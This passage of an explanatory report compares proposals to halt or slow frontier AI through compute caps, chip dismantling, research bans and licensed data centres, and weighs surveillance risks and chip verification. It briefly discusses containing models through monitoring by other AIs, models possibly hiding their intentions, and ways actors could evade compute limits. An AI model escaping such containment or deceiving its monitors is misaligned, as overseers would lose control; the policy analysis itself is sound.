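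Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, helped draft an early treaty of this kind in 2023. Its main provision was a worldwide compute cap. More recent designs differ mostly in what they would do with the chips. MIRI would keep them under inspection, Krueger would get rid of them, and the AI Futures Project would use them to build better AI slowly.

### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two governments would form an Executive Council, which would oversee a new technical agency.

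The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the rules limit compute instead. Members would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

For a training run between the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the cap of 10^24, a developer would have to show the agency its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. The agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions to the cap for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

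A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't take those weights back, but they might be able to stop people from improving the models much.

Owners would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips ran existing models or did other permitted work, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one, but the Council could limit yearly production.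 Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

A user of today's chatbots might therefore notice little at first, except that no better ones appeared.

Under the voting rules, the agency's director could lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A fixed limit becomes less effective as AI methods improve, so the two governments would have to keep agreeing to lower it, and either could block a lasting reduction by withholding its approval. The same rule would also prevent either government from loosening the limits alone.

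### What 16 chips can do

The 16-chip limit determines how much training could happen where inspectors aren't looking. If training uses 40 percent of each H100's 10^15 operations per second, 16 chips together perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

They would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which gives 7.3 days and two years.

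The limit therefore makes it impractical to reach the cap with one unmonitored cluster. Few people would start a five-year training run, since their methods and chips would be out of date long before it finished. The limit also does not affect most people, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

But the limit doesn't prevent smaller runs that need inspectors' approval under the agreement. In one year, 16 chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 20 times the level at which approval is required. In five weeks, they could pass around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the point at which early versions of GPT-3 learned to add and multiply. Scher and colleagues accept that people could do this and think training on this scale is probably safe with current methods.

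The limit on further training of older models is also easy to break. Someone could download a powerful model released before the agreement and train it past the limit without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. Sixteen chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

A group could also combine several small clusters. Twenty clusters of 16 chips would cost about $10 million in total at 2025 prices, and could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months if the training could be spread efficiently between them. This would be illegal, because the agreement would treat chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but enforcers would still have to detect it.

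All these figures get worse as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year. After about a year and a half, 16 chips running for a year could achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After four years, the limit would be a fifth of an H100, about as powerful as one good home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

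### Banning research

They would avoid this problem by restricting research itself, both because progress is steady and because it sometimes comes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach's team, as described earlier, estimated a far larger reduction for large training runs. Regulators might have no time to lower the limits after another discovery like that. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips.

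The agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would also make a secret data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity

The agency would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

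The agency would often struggle to tell research it should ban from research it should allow. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model may have found one that also works for a chatbot. The agency would have to judge such cases constantly, and if it were cautious, it might ban a good deal of useful science.

Scher and colleagues offer several precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, geneticists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments. The United States also restricted encryption as a military technology until 1996, but what happened with RSA makes this precedent less encouraging.

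Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. A ban would probably break up the large organised teams. It would have less effect on small groups with an unusual idea and ordinary computers, and MIRI's study of past improvements suggests that they could still make progress.

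### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues describe six stages through which governments might adopt the agreement. They call this one possible path and don't recommend it over others. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to start AI cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and would begin tracking chips. In the second, they would exchange yearly confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them in the third stage, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth.

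Light regulation could provide much of what the first two stages need. The third stage is much harder because it requires governments to accept limits on their own work.

The fifth stage is research on how to build superintelligence safely, and the sixth is building it. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need protection against misuse, and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

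Belrose's objection to pauses applies here, because researchers would have to build that record mostly on models from before the halt. Scher and colleagues would answer that learning on more capable models is too dangerous. Their other reason not to wait for better models to study is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

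### Dismantling the supply chain

Krueger would go further and dismantle the supply chain. Governments would start by closing the factories of TSMC and of competitors a few years behind, such as Samsung and Intel. They would also stop ASML from making lithography machines, and might include Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for them. Governments could compensate the owners by buying the companies.

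Governments would then buy back the chips, perhaps at well above the market price, to encourage people to hand over any that officials hadn't found. They might also have to watch some of the people who used to work in the industry, to stop anyone from rebuilding it in secret. An international commitment, with ways for countries to check on one another, would make these measures more durable.

The chips alone would cost roughly $600 billion. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, when an H100 cost about $31,000. The true figure could be very different. Old chips lose value and newer ones provide more computing power per dollar, which would lower the cost, but Krueger's premium would raise it. The shareholders of Nvidia and TSMC would also want compensation for much more than chips.

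Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI if hardware went back a decade, because phones and laptops haven't improved much in that time. This probably understates the loss. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips, so closing the factories would affect people who never use a chatbot. Governments could spare some production lines, but they would then have to check what those lines made, and dismantling is supposed to avoid some of that inspection.

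Scher and colleagues think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they think inspectors could track them and people would lose a great deal without them. They therefore disagree with Krueger largely about how far governments can trust inspections.

Krueger also fears that if governments wait, they might gradually turn to mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, or a disaster might frighten them into bombing data centres. His proposal works less well the longer they wait, since there will be more chips to find, and the chips they miss will be able to run more powerful models.

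### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario it would like to see happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group calls Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

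Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. They would also trace existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of them. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check what the other was doing.

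Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models in these data centres and selling access to them. The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable the models could be and raise it together, at the same rate. They would raise it faster in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when the models were about as capable as the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these models would then work on alignment, medicine and most other problems. People would give AI control over things like nuclear weapons and let it build superintelligence only once they were very certain that the models were aligned, perhaps around 2040.

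A capability ceiling is harder to apply than a compute cap. If nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, a developer might exceed the ceiling by accident. Plan A relies on containment to make this survivable. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AI from other companies and countries would monitor each model and report anything suspicious to a person. This would rule out new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

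Alexander admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence. The break-ins of summer 2026 suggest that weaker models might also be hard to contain. A purpose-built site with years of preparation should do better, but its models would also be far more capable.

Plan A would also make AI research public. Outsiders could see training code, model designs and experimental results, and experts among them could check claims about safety. The governments could agree to ban methods that looked dangerous. Companies would have less reason to race for new algorithms, because they couldn't keep a discovery to themselves and profit from it. But a covert project could use every published improvement without doing the research.

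How the governments would settle disagreements is unclear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but objects that the deal has no decision procedures. The omission matters more for Plan A than for the MIRI agreement. If the American and Chinese governments can't agree under MIRI's rules, the existing limits stay in force. Plan A requires them to agree repeatedly on how fast to raise the ceiling and which methods to ban, while their companies and armed forces have something to gain or lose.

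In return for people's patience, governments in the scenario would pay everyone a yearly dividend, starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million by 2035, from an economy growing at double-digit or even triple-digit rates. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Lee and others who doubt that AI will become so powerful have no reason to expect this growth either. Alexander accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

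In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he thinks there would still be roughly a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it did. That is higher than the 10 percent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable, although Kokotajlo may be counting disasters that some people would survive. He supports Plan A because he thinks the realistic alternatives are worse.

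### Plan A or a full shutdown

The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative called Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier development. Progress would slow at least tenfold. Governments would ban research on better algorithms, and computer scientists would come to regard such research much as biologists regard human cloning. The halt would last about a decade. Governments would then have to decide what to do, and Kokotajlo's team suspects that they would adopt something like Plan A.

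The table compares these designs. The last column gives the likely position if an agreement broke down.

| Design | What it bans | What survives | Intended length | If it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research that could lead to superintelligence | Existing models, smaller training runs, monitored chips and factories | No end date, possibly decades | States still have data centres and could soon resume large training runs |
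| Krueger's dismantling | Advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | Older and less powerful computers, and models that can run on them | Open-ended | States must first rebuild the industry, unless they have hidden chips |
| Plan A | Models above a rising ceiling, unmonitored training and methods judged dangerous | Commercial AI, which keeps improving, and new chips in inspected sites | Until about 2040 | States have more chips and much better models, and perhaps better alignment methods |
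| Plan S | Frontier development and research on better algorithms | Very slow progress | About a decade before the next step | States may be better prepared, or may be at war or facing an overhang |

The AI Futures Project says that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Plan S is simpler and gives governments fewer ways to make mistakes. But AI companies would have strong reasons to fight it, whereas Plan A lets them stay in business.

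Kokotajlo's team prefers Plan A largely because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He thinks that if a halt is likely to fail within a decade or two, governments should use the time to make AI safe, and that highly capable models would help them do it. If a shutdown collapsed after ten years, alignment research might not have advanced much.

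One reader of the announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that Plan A does too little to prevent the discovery of a much more efficient algorithm. Another pointed out that Plan A would make such a discovery more dangerous, because it lets computing power grow while holding algorithms back. Suppose the computing power in use grows a hundredfold under Plan A, and somebody then makes training ten times as efficient. Developers could then train with the equivalent of a thousand times the original computing power. Under a shutdown that kept computing power constant, the same discovery would give them the equivalent of ten times the original.

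A third participant suggested the opposite arrangement, "Plan A*", in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That depends on how much researchers need chips to invent better methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after 15 years a given amount of compute would achieve what took about 14 million times as much at the start. At 1.35-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for very small training runs, the multiple would be only about 90.

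The first LessWrong reader would also punish researchers for sharing discoveries, since free publication of ideas such as the Transformer did so much to advance the field. American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories to check compliance. Someone else replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could use it in secret. The first reader conceded that extinction would probably still follow within a few years, but thought any delay would give humanity more time to find a way out. The AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI, though it was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support.

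They disagree partly because they have different expectations of how hard alignment will be. The reader put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the major laboratories continued roughly as before. For someone that pessimistic, models as clever as the best human scientists are part of the danger, and a plan to build millions of them makes little sense. Kokotajlo's team thinks such models could do useful work under safeguards even if they weren't fully aligned.

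They also disagree about what people would do with a longer delay. Another reader proposed using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The AI Futures Project answered that raising the whole population's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years and probably more than 60. If only some people became more intelligent, they might build superintelligence sooner.

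The risk of hidden chips favours Plan A over a shutdown. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage if everyone else had much larger data centres and better models, but under a shutdown it might be the most powerful AI project in the world. The danger would be greater if governments had destroyed the other chips, because they would have little hardware for catching up. Plan A's protection is also limited, since Alexander reports an estimate that a project using the missing 1.5 percent of a country's chips could reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade.

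How dangerous it would be for either plan to fail therefore depends on when it failed and what states had hidden. If the agreement broke down after five years and nobody had many secret chips, a shutdown would probably leave the world safer than Plan A would, especially if governments had dismantled the factories. Under Plan A, chips and models would already have improved, but alignment research would have had little time to produce results. If the agreement broke down after 15 years, Plan A might have produced reliable alignment methods, or it might have produced nearly superintelligent models that still couldn't be trusted.

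## Whether strict controls would threaten freedom

Each of these designs gives someone the power to decide what the world's AI chips may do, or whether anyone may have them. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a specialist who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues that this power could itself cause a catastrophe.

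The essay argues that if governments delayed AI by controlling the world's compute, whoever ran the controls would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and compute is so important. A ruler could use that power to create a permanent authoritarian society. The essay argues that this is especially dangerous while democracy is in retreat, and that the result could be worse than extinction because it might involve vast suffering. People who want a halt often leave out this risk, according to the essay, when they present the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a delay that hardly matters in the long run.

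The essay argues that the risks of strict controls are probably significantly greater than the risks they would prevent, but it gives no estimate of either. It accepts some export controls and some rules that make sellers check who their customers are, but argues that the danger grows as controls get stricter.

### Why AI chips are unlike uranium

Supporters of strict controls often reply that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. *Light Regulation or Strict Compute Limits* answers that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station uses its uranium for electricity without knowing anything about the homes and factories it supplies. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so an inspector can't tell whether a chip is being put to a forbidden one without finding out what its user is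 doing.

A device that exposed forbidden uses and kept all other uses private would solve this problem. The author spent months looking for one and concluded that it probably doesn't exist. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful that engineers can build tamper-resistant checks into chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. Until such checks exist, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

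The author exaggerates in claiming that such controls would intrude on all people and industries. Under the MIRI agreement, someone with a laptop or a few AI chips would not be inspected. The objection is much stronger for data centres, through which most people use AI. Inspectors might be able to check, without reading customers' questions, that a data centre isn't training a new model. But to check that nobody is using an existing model for banned research, they would almost certainly have to read some of those questions.

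*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar complaint about Plan A. Governments would tap the optical cables in data centres and could read the traffic as plain text. In the plan's forecast, almost the whole economy runs on AI, so governments could read almost everything.

Plan A's main protection is "zero data retention", meaning AI companies don't store what their customers type. But the critic points out the plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers on those terms. Another 100 million would come with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If all three allowances were fully used, about 99.9 percent of the computing power would have no guarantee at all. The plan also has no way to make either government keep its promise, so the critic expects governments to drop this protection.

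The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and even without its ban on new open-weight models. It conceded that governments might start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the alternatives carried the same risk. It argued that only a full shutdown could seriously claim to be less worrying on surveillance. This is a reasonable reply to someone who prefers another plan for building superintelligence, but customers' privacy would still depend on two governments behaving well.

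### The comparison with medicines

Scott Alexander thinks critics exaggerate what chip rules would do to ordinary people. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), he compares Plan A to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them have to register and admit inspectors. Pharmacists also record each sale in a database that doctors can check.

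Alexander distinguishes the direct effect of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly affects people who want cocaine, but it has also led to armed police raids, street searches and drug cartels. The rules on medicines have had no such effects, though they are still a nuisance. Doctors fill in more forms, and patients miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and people who don't make or use these drugs hardly notice the rules. Alexander thinks chip factories would be even easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

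He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, which is small beside the 30 percent a year by which the price of computing power falls. He also concedes three substantial costs:

- The chip industry would go from about average to among the most heavily regulated 5 percent of American industries.
- Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while.
- Companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

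Alexander adds that controls that look strict already exist and hardly anyone objects. American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to vet some of their customers, and banks have to know whom their customers pay. AI companies also monitor conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. These examples are good evidence against the idea that any check on chip buyers leads to dictatorship. They are less reassuring about Plan A's access to data centres, because a government can arrest people and a company that reads its customers' messages can't.

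The comparison with medicines works well for making and selling chips, but less well for using them. Drug regulators mostly want to know who has the pills, whereas an AI inspector also needs to know what the chips are computing. Drug regulators can also tolerate some leakage, because a few thousand pills on the black market may badly hurt some people but don't put civilisation at risk. A government that believed a few thousand missing chips could lead to extinction would have a much stronger reason to search for them, and based on Alexander's own distinction, we should expect those searches to do the worst harm.

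### Who would hold the power otherwise

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their agreement, because it centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they think unrestricted development is much more dangerous to freedom. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to create institutions that could share or restrain that power.

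This reply depends on superintelligence being possible and obeying its owners. Someone who doubts that it is possible has no reason to accept new inspection powers to prevent it. Scher and colleagues themselves don't expect developers to learn in time how to make it obey, and a superintelligence that obeyed nobody wouldn't make its owners dictators. Their main argument for a halt is therefore still the risk of extinction. The risk of a company dictatorship strengthens the case for a halt only to the extent that alignment might succeed.

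Plan A tries to spread power out. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan forecasts about ten AI companies in 2035, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Companies would have to publish their research so that others with the same hardware could build comparable models. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is less confident than the plan's designers, because a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open-weight models and leave out the duty to publish.

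One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* generalised this worry, arguing that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar version that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and that they would always have reason to prefer that version. This is too pessimistic about governments that face elections and courts, though neither would restrain the Chinese government.

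Krueger would avoid the threat to freedom by leaving nobody with AI chips. In *systematically dismantle the ai compute supply chain*, he objects to a documentary, *The AI Doc*, that offers a choice between locking AI down and letting it rip. As he summarises it, locking AI down means the government spies on everything people do, and letting it rip means terrorists kill billions with biological weapons. He once saw the choice that way too, but in 2023 he realised that AI progress depended on enormous investment in hardware, so governments could remove the hardware instead. He thinks watching the chip industry's former employees would be nothing like mass surveillance.

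Dismantling the chips is the best answer to the uranium objection, because inspectors wouldn't have to sort good uses from bad ones. It would also leave no large stock of compute for a dictator to control. But everyone would lose the good uses too, and governments would still have to search for chips that owners hadn't handed over. Krueger accepts that the longer governments waited to begin, the more tempted they would be to spy on people.

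### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher) worries that even a pause meant to be short could last indefinitely. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would adopt open-ended restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

His examples of moratoriums that ended quickly include the 1974 halt to genetic experiments and the 2014 pause in "gain of function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Others lasted. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. The United States never banned new nuclear power stations, but its nuclear capacity has hardly grown since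 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding restrictions.

Barnett expects an AI pause to follow the second pattern. If companies had to prove that a model wasn't hiding its intentions, they might not manage it for decades. The overhang would also grow every year, making politicians more afraid to end the pause. People who wanted to protect their jobs or disliked change might join the campaign to keep the pause.

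He thinks a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, though he is uncertain. Any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich, and governments haven't even managed to eliminate tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. Chips would also keep getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised it elevenfold, falling prices would cancel the increase in about a decade. To stop better algorithms as well, governments would have to police what people ordinarily consider free speech. The damage might outlast the pause, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

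People would also lose the potential benefits of AI. Barnett mentions cures for disease and ageing, and incomes that might be several orders of magnitude higher. He thinks many longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, care too little about people alive today, many of whom would die before a long pause ended. In the extreme case, people would come to see a world without advanced AI as natural and never build it, but he doesn't consider this very likely.

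A critic replied that most people and governments would rather abandon the pause than live under totalitarian rule, so the danger was small. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies. Barnett's own examples partly support the critic, because countries have kept up bans on cloning and nuclear tests without a global police state. But few people want to clone a human, and nuclear tests are hard to hide, whereas AI would be very profitable and, if costs kept falling, increasingly easy to develop in secret. The threat to freedom therefore comes more from the extra policing a pause would need each year than from its length.

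Barnett would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the arguments he had seen came close to showing that. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. They disagree largely about how much evidence a government needs before it takes powers that may become permanent.

### Who would bear the burden

The designs burden different people.

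| Who | MIRI agreement | Krueger's dismantling | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Inspectors track every AI chip, and output may be limited | Their advanced factories close, perhaps with compensation | They register and sell only to licensed customers |
| Data centres | They admit inspectors and switch off chips that nobody can check | They lose their AI chips | They admit auditors and install ways to halt the chips |
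| Researchers | They may not work on many kinds of AI research | Some former chip-industry staff may be watched | They must publish, and may not use methods judged dangerous |
| Owners of ordinary computers | Nothing at first | New devices may be less powerful | Nothing at first, perhaps a tax or altered chips later |
| Users of open-weight models | They keep existing models but can't train them much further | They can run only what fits on the remaining hardware | They keep existing models but get no new ones |

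Researchers would lose the most freedom under the MIRI agreement. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues describe these methods as non-invasive, which is hard to reconcile with intelligence agencies taking an interest in researchers. Inspectors would also treat any new method in the medium-sized training runs the agreement allows as evidence of banned research. A scientist with a harmless new idea would therefore have good reason to keep quiet about it.

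Under Plan A, researchers could work on most things but couldn't keep their results secret. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, objected that a cadre of elites would decide which research was permissible. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's designers deny that it creates a central planner. American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous lines of research, they say, but someone would still have to decide which lines those were. The designers point to the openness of the research as a check on the regulators' decisions.

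The loss to users of open-weight models is harder to judge. People can run these models on their own hardware, where no company or government sees their questions or can cut them off. Astral Codex Ten suggests the ban might make little difference to them, because the latest open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train. If a model cost $10 billion in 2030, companies might not give it away even if the law allowed them to. Nobody would search people's computers for old models, but if the best models ran only in monitored data centres, anyone who wanted privacy would have to use an increasingly outdated one.

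### When ordinary computers become powerful enough

All three designs try to spare laptops and phones. According to Alexander, Plan A's designers estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, governments might limit it through tradable permits or have companies redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander doesn't expect this doubling until the mid-2030s, unless AI causes an economic boom.

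Better algorithms could make this a problem sooner. If the compute needed to train today's frontier models fell threefold each year, the share of the world's devices needed to train one would drop to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent after three years, even if nobody made any more devices. That would still be millions of devices, and linking them would be very inefficient, so a covert project would do better with gaming computers.

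IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre processors were only about three times as fast as consumer graphics cards at training large models in 2025. On that estimate, roughly 48 consumer cards would match the 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement lets people keep unmonitored. If algorithms improved threefold a year and regulators lowered the limit to match, a single card would reach the limit in about three and a half years. It would take less than two years if algorithms improved tenfold a year, and about 13 years at 1.35-fold, the slow rate estimated for very small training runs.

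Regulators would then have to register gaming computers, alter their chips or accept a growing risk. A chip altered so that it couldn't train AI might be worse at other jobs, because graphics and AI rely on much the same arithmetic. Many people who build their own computers also strongly object to hardware that restricts what its owner may do.

Scher and colleagues would rather restrict research than monitor home computers. If the research ban failed, people who had already accepted limits on research might soon have their home computers monitored too. Krueger's plan has the same weakness, because some computers would remain and people could keep using them to develop better methods.

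### What safeguards could prevent

Supporters of strict controls propose several safeguards, including shared control by the United States and China. Under the MIRI agreement, neither could permanently change the limits without the other, and under Plan A each would audit the other's data centres. This would make it harder for one government to build a superintelligence in secret and use it against everyone else. But it would do little to protect people whose own government wanted to spy on them, since the other government might not object, and the two could agree to drop a privacy rule that both found inconvenient.

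Scher and colleagues also want the new powers to be narrow. A law could let inspectors count chips and check training runs while forbidding them to pass customers' data to the police. Courts could enforce such a law where they are independent. But officials sometimes stretch their powers, as the Commerce Department seems to have done when it used export rules against Claude Fable 5. A technical limit on what inspectors could see would be much safer than a legal one, but it would require the kind of device that *Draconian measures* looked for and couldn't find.

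Plan A is the most transparent because it would make AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Outsiders could also challenge an unjustified ban. The MIRI agreement can't be as open, because publishing the dangerous research would defeat the purpose of banning it. Neither plan's openness would reveal what an intelligence agency did with the messages it collected.

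An expiry date would address Barnett's worry most directly. If the controls lapsed unless legislatures renewed them, officials would have to keep defending them in public. But with a fixed end date, every developer would know when to have its chips ready, and the German moratorium shows how easily a government can extend a short ban. The MIRI agreement has conditions for ending the halt but no date. Plan A's target is 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox note that it would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. The people who decided whether those conditions had been met might also be the ones who would lose their powers when the controls ended.

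## Whether hidden chips and forbidden training can be found

Governments won't keep to a limit on compute for long if they can't tell whether others are cheating. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that already exist, keep track of new ones, and check what the known chips are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually become confident that others were following rules on large-scale AI work. The working paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been peer reviewed. It defines "large-scale" as thousands of chips running for several months, which includes a frontier training run. But a run at MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would need only a few hundred H100s for three months, so the conclusion doesn't cover the smaller breaches that a strict cap would also have to prevent.

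### Finding the chips that already exist

Most of the world's AI computing power is easy to find. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that about 99 percent of it is in large data centres that governments could declare. Inspectors could compare those declarations with sales records from Nvidia and other suppliers, then count the chips on site. Satellite images and financial records might point to undeclared sites.

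Physical inspections could begin immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because they need access to data centres but no new technology. The paper describes tracking chips as more promising than searching for secret data centres. That seems right, since chip purchases leave records of orders and payments, whereas data centres look much alike from outside.

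Public information would not be enough to find hidden chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found more than 500 systems in public sources and estimated that these were only 10 to 20 percent of those in existence. Inspectors with suppliers' records should do much better, but even those records may not show where all the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left some 50,000 unaccounted for. Journalists have suggested that they may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

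Honest mistakes would also produce gaps in the count. Chips break or sit in warehouses, and nobody has an exact figure for the world's stock. If the estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were 2 percent too high, inspectors would search for 400,000 H100-equivalents that didn't exist. A suspicious government would struggle to tell that error from a secret stockpile.

### The estimate that 98.5 percent could be found

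The AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of chips relies on the same two facts. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centres too big to hide and that customer records would lead inspectors to most of the rest.

In its own modelling, the project assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal. It then gives an 80 percent probability that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a scenario where the world has about 200 million by early 2029.

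That range is a share of the world's chips, but Scott Alexander also applies the 98.5 percent to China's chips alone. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9 percent of the world's stock, so 1.4 percent of the world's chips would be about 15 percent of China's.

A government that began hiding chips several years before a deal might also hide more of them than the model assumes. Smuggling has already put an estimated 3 percent of the world's stock in China, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss. The Chinese government might find those chips and declare them, but American inspectors couldn't rely on sales records to check that it had declared them all. This problem should shrink as production grows, because the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would be about 0.3 percent of a stock of 200 million.

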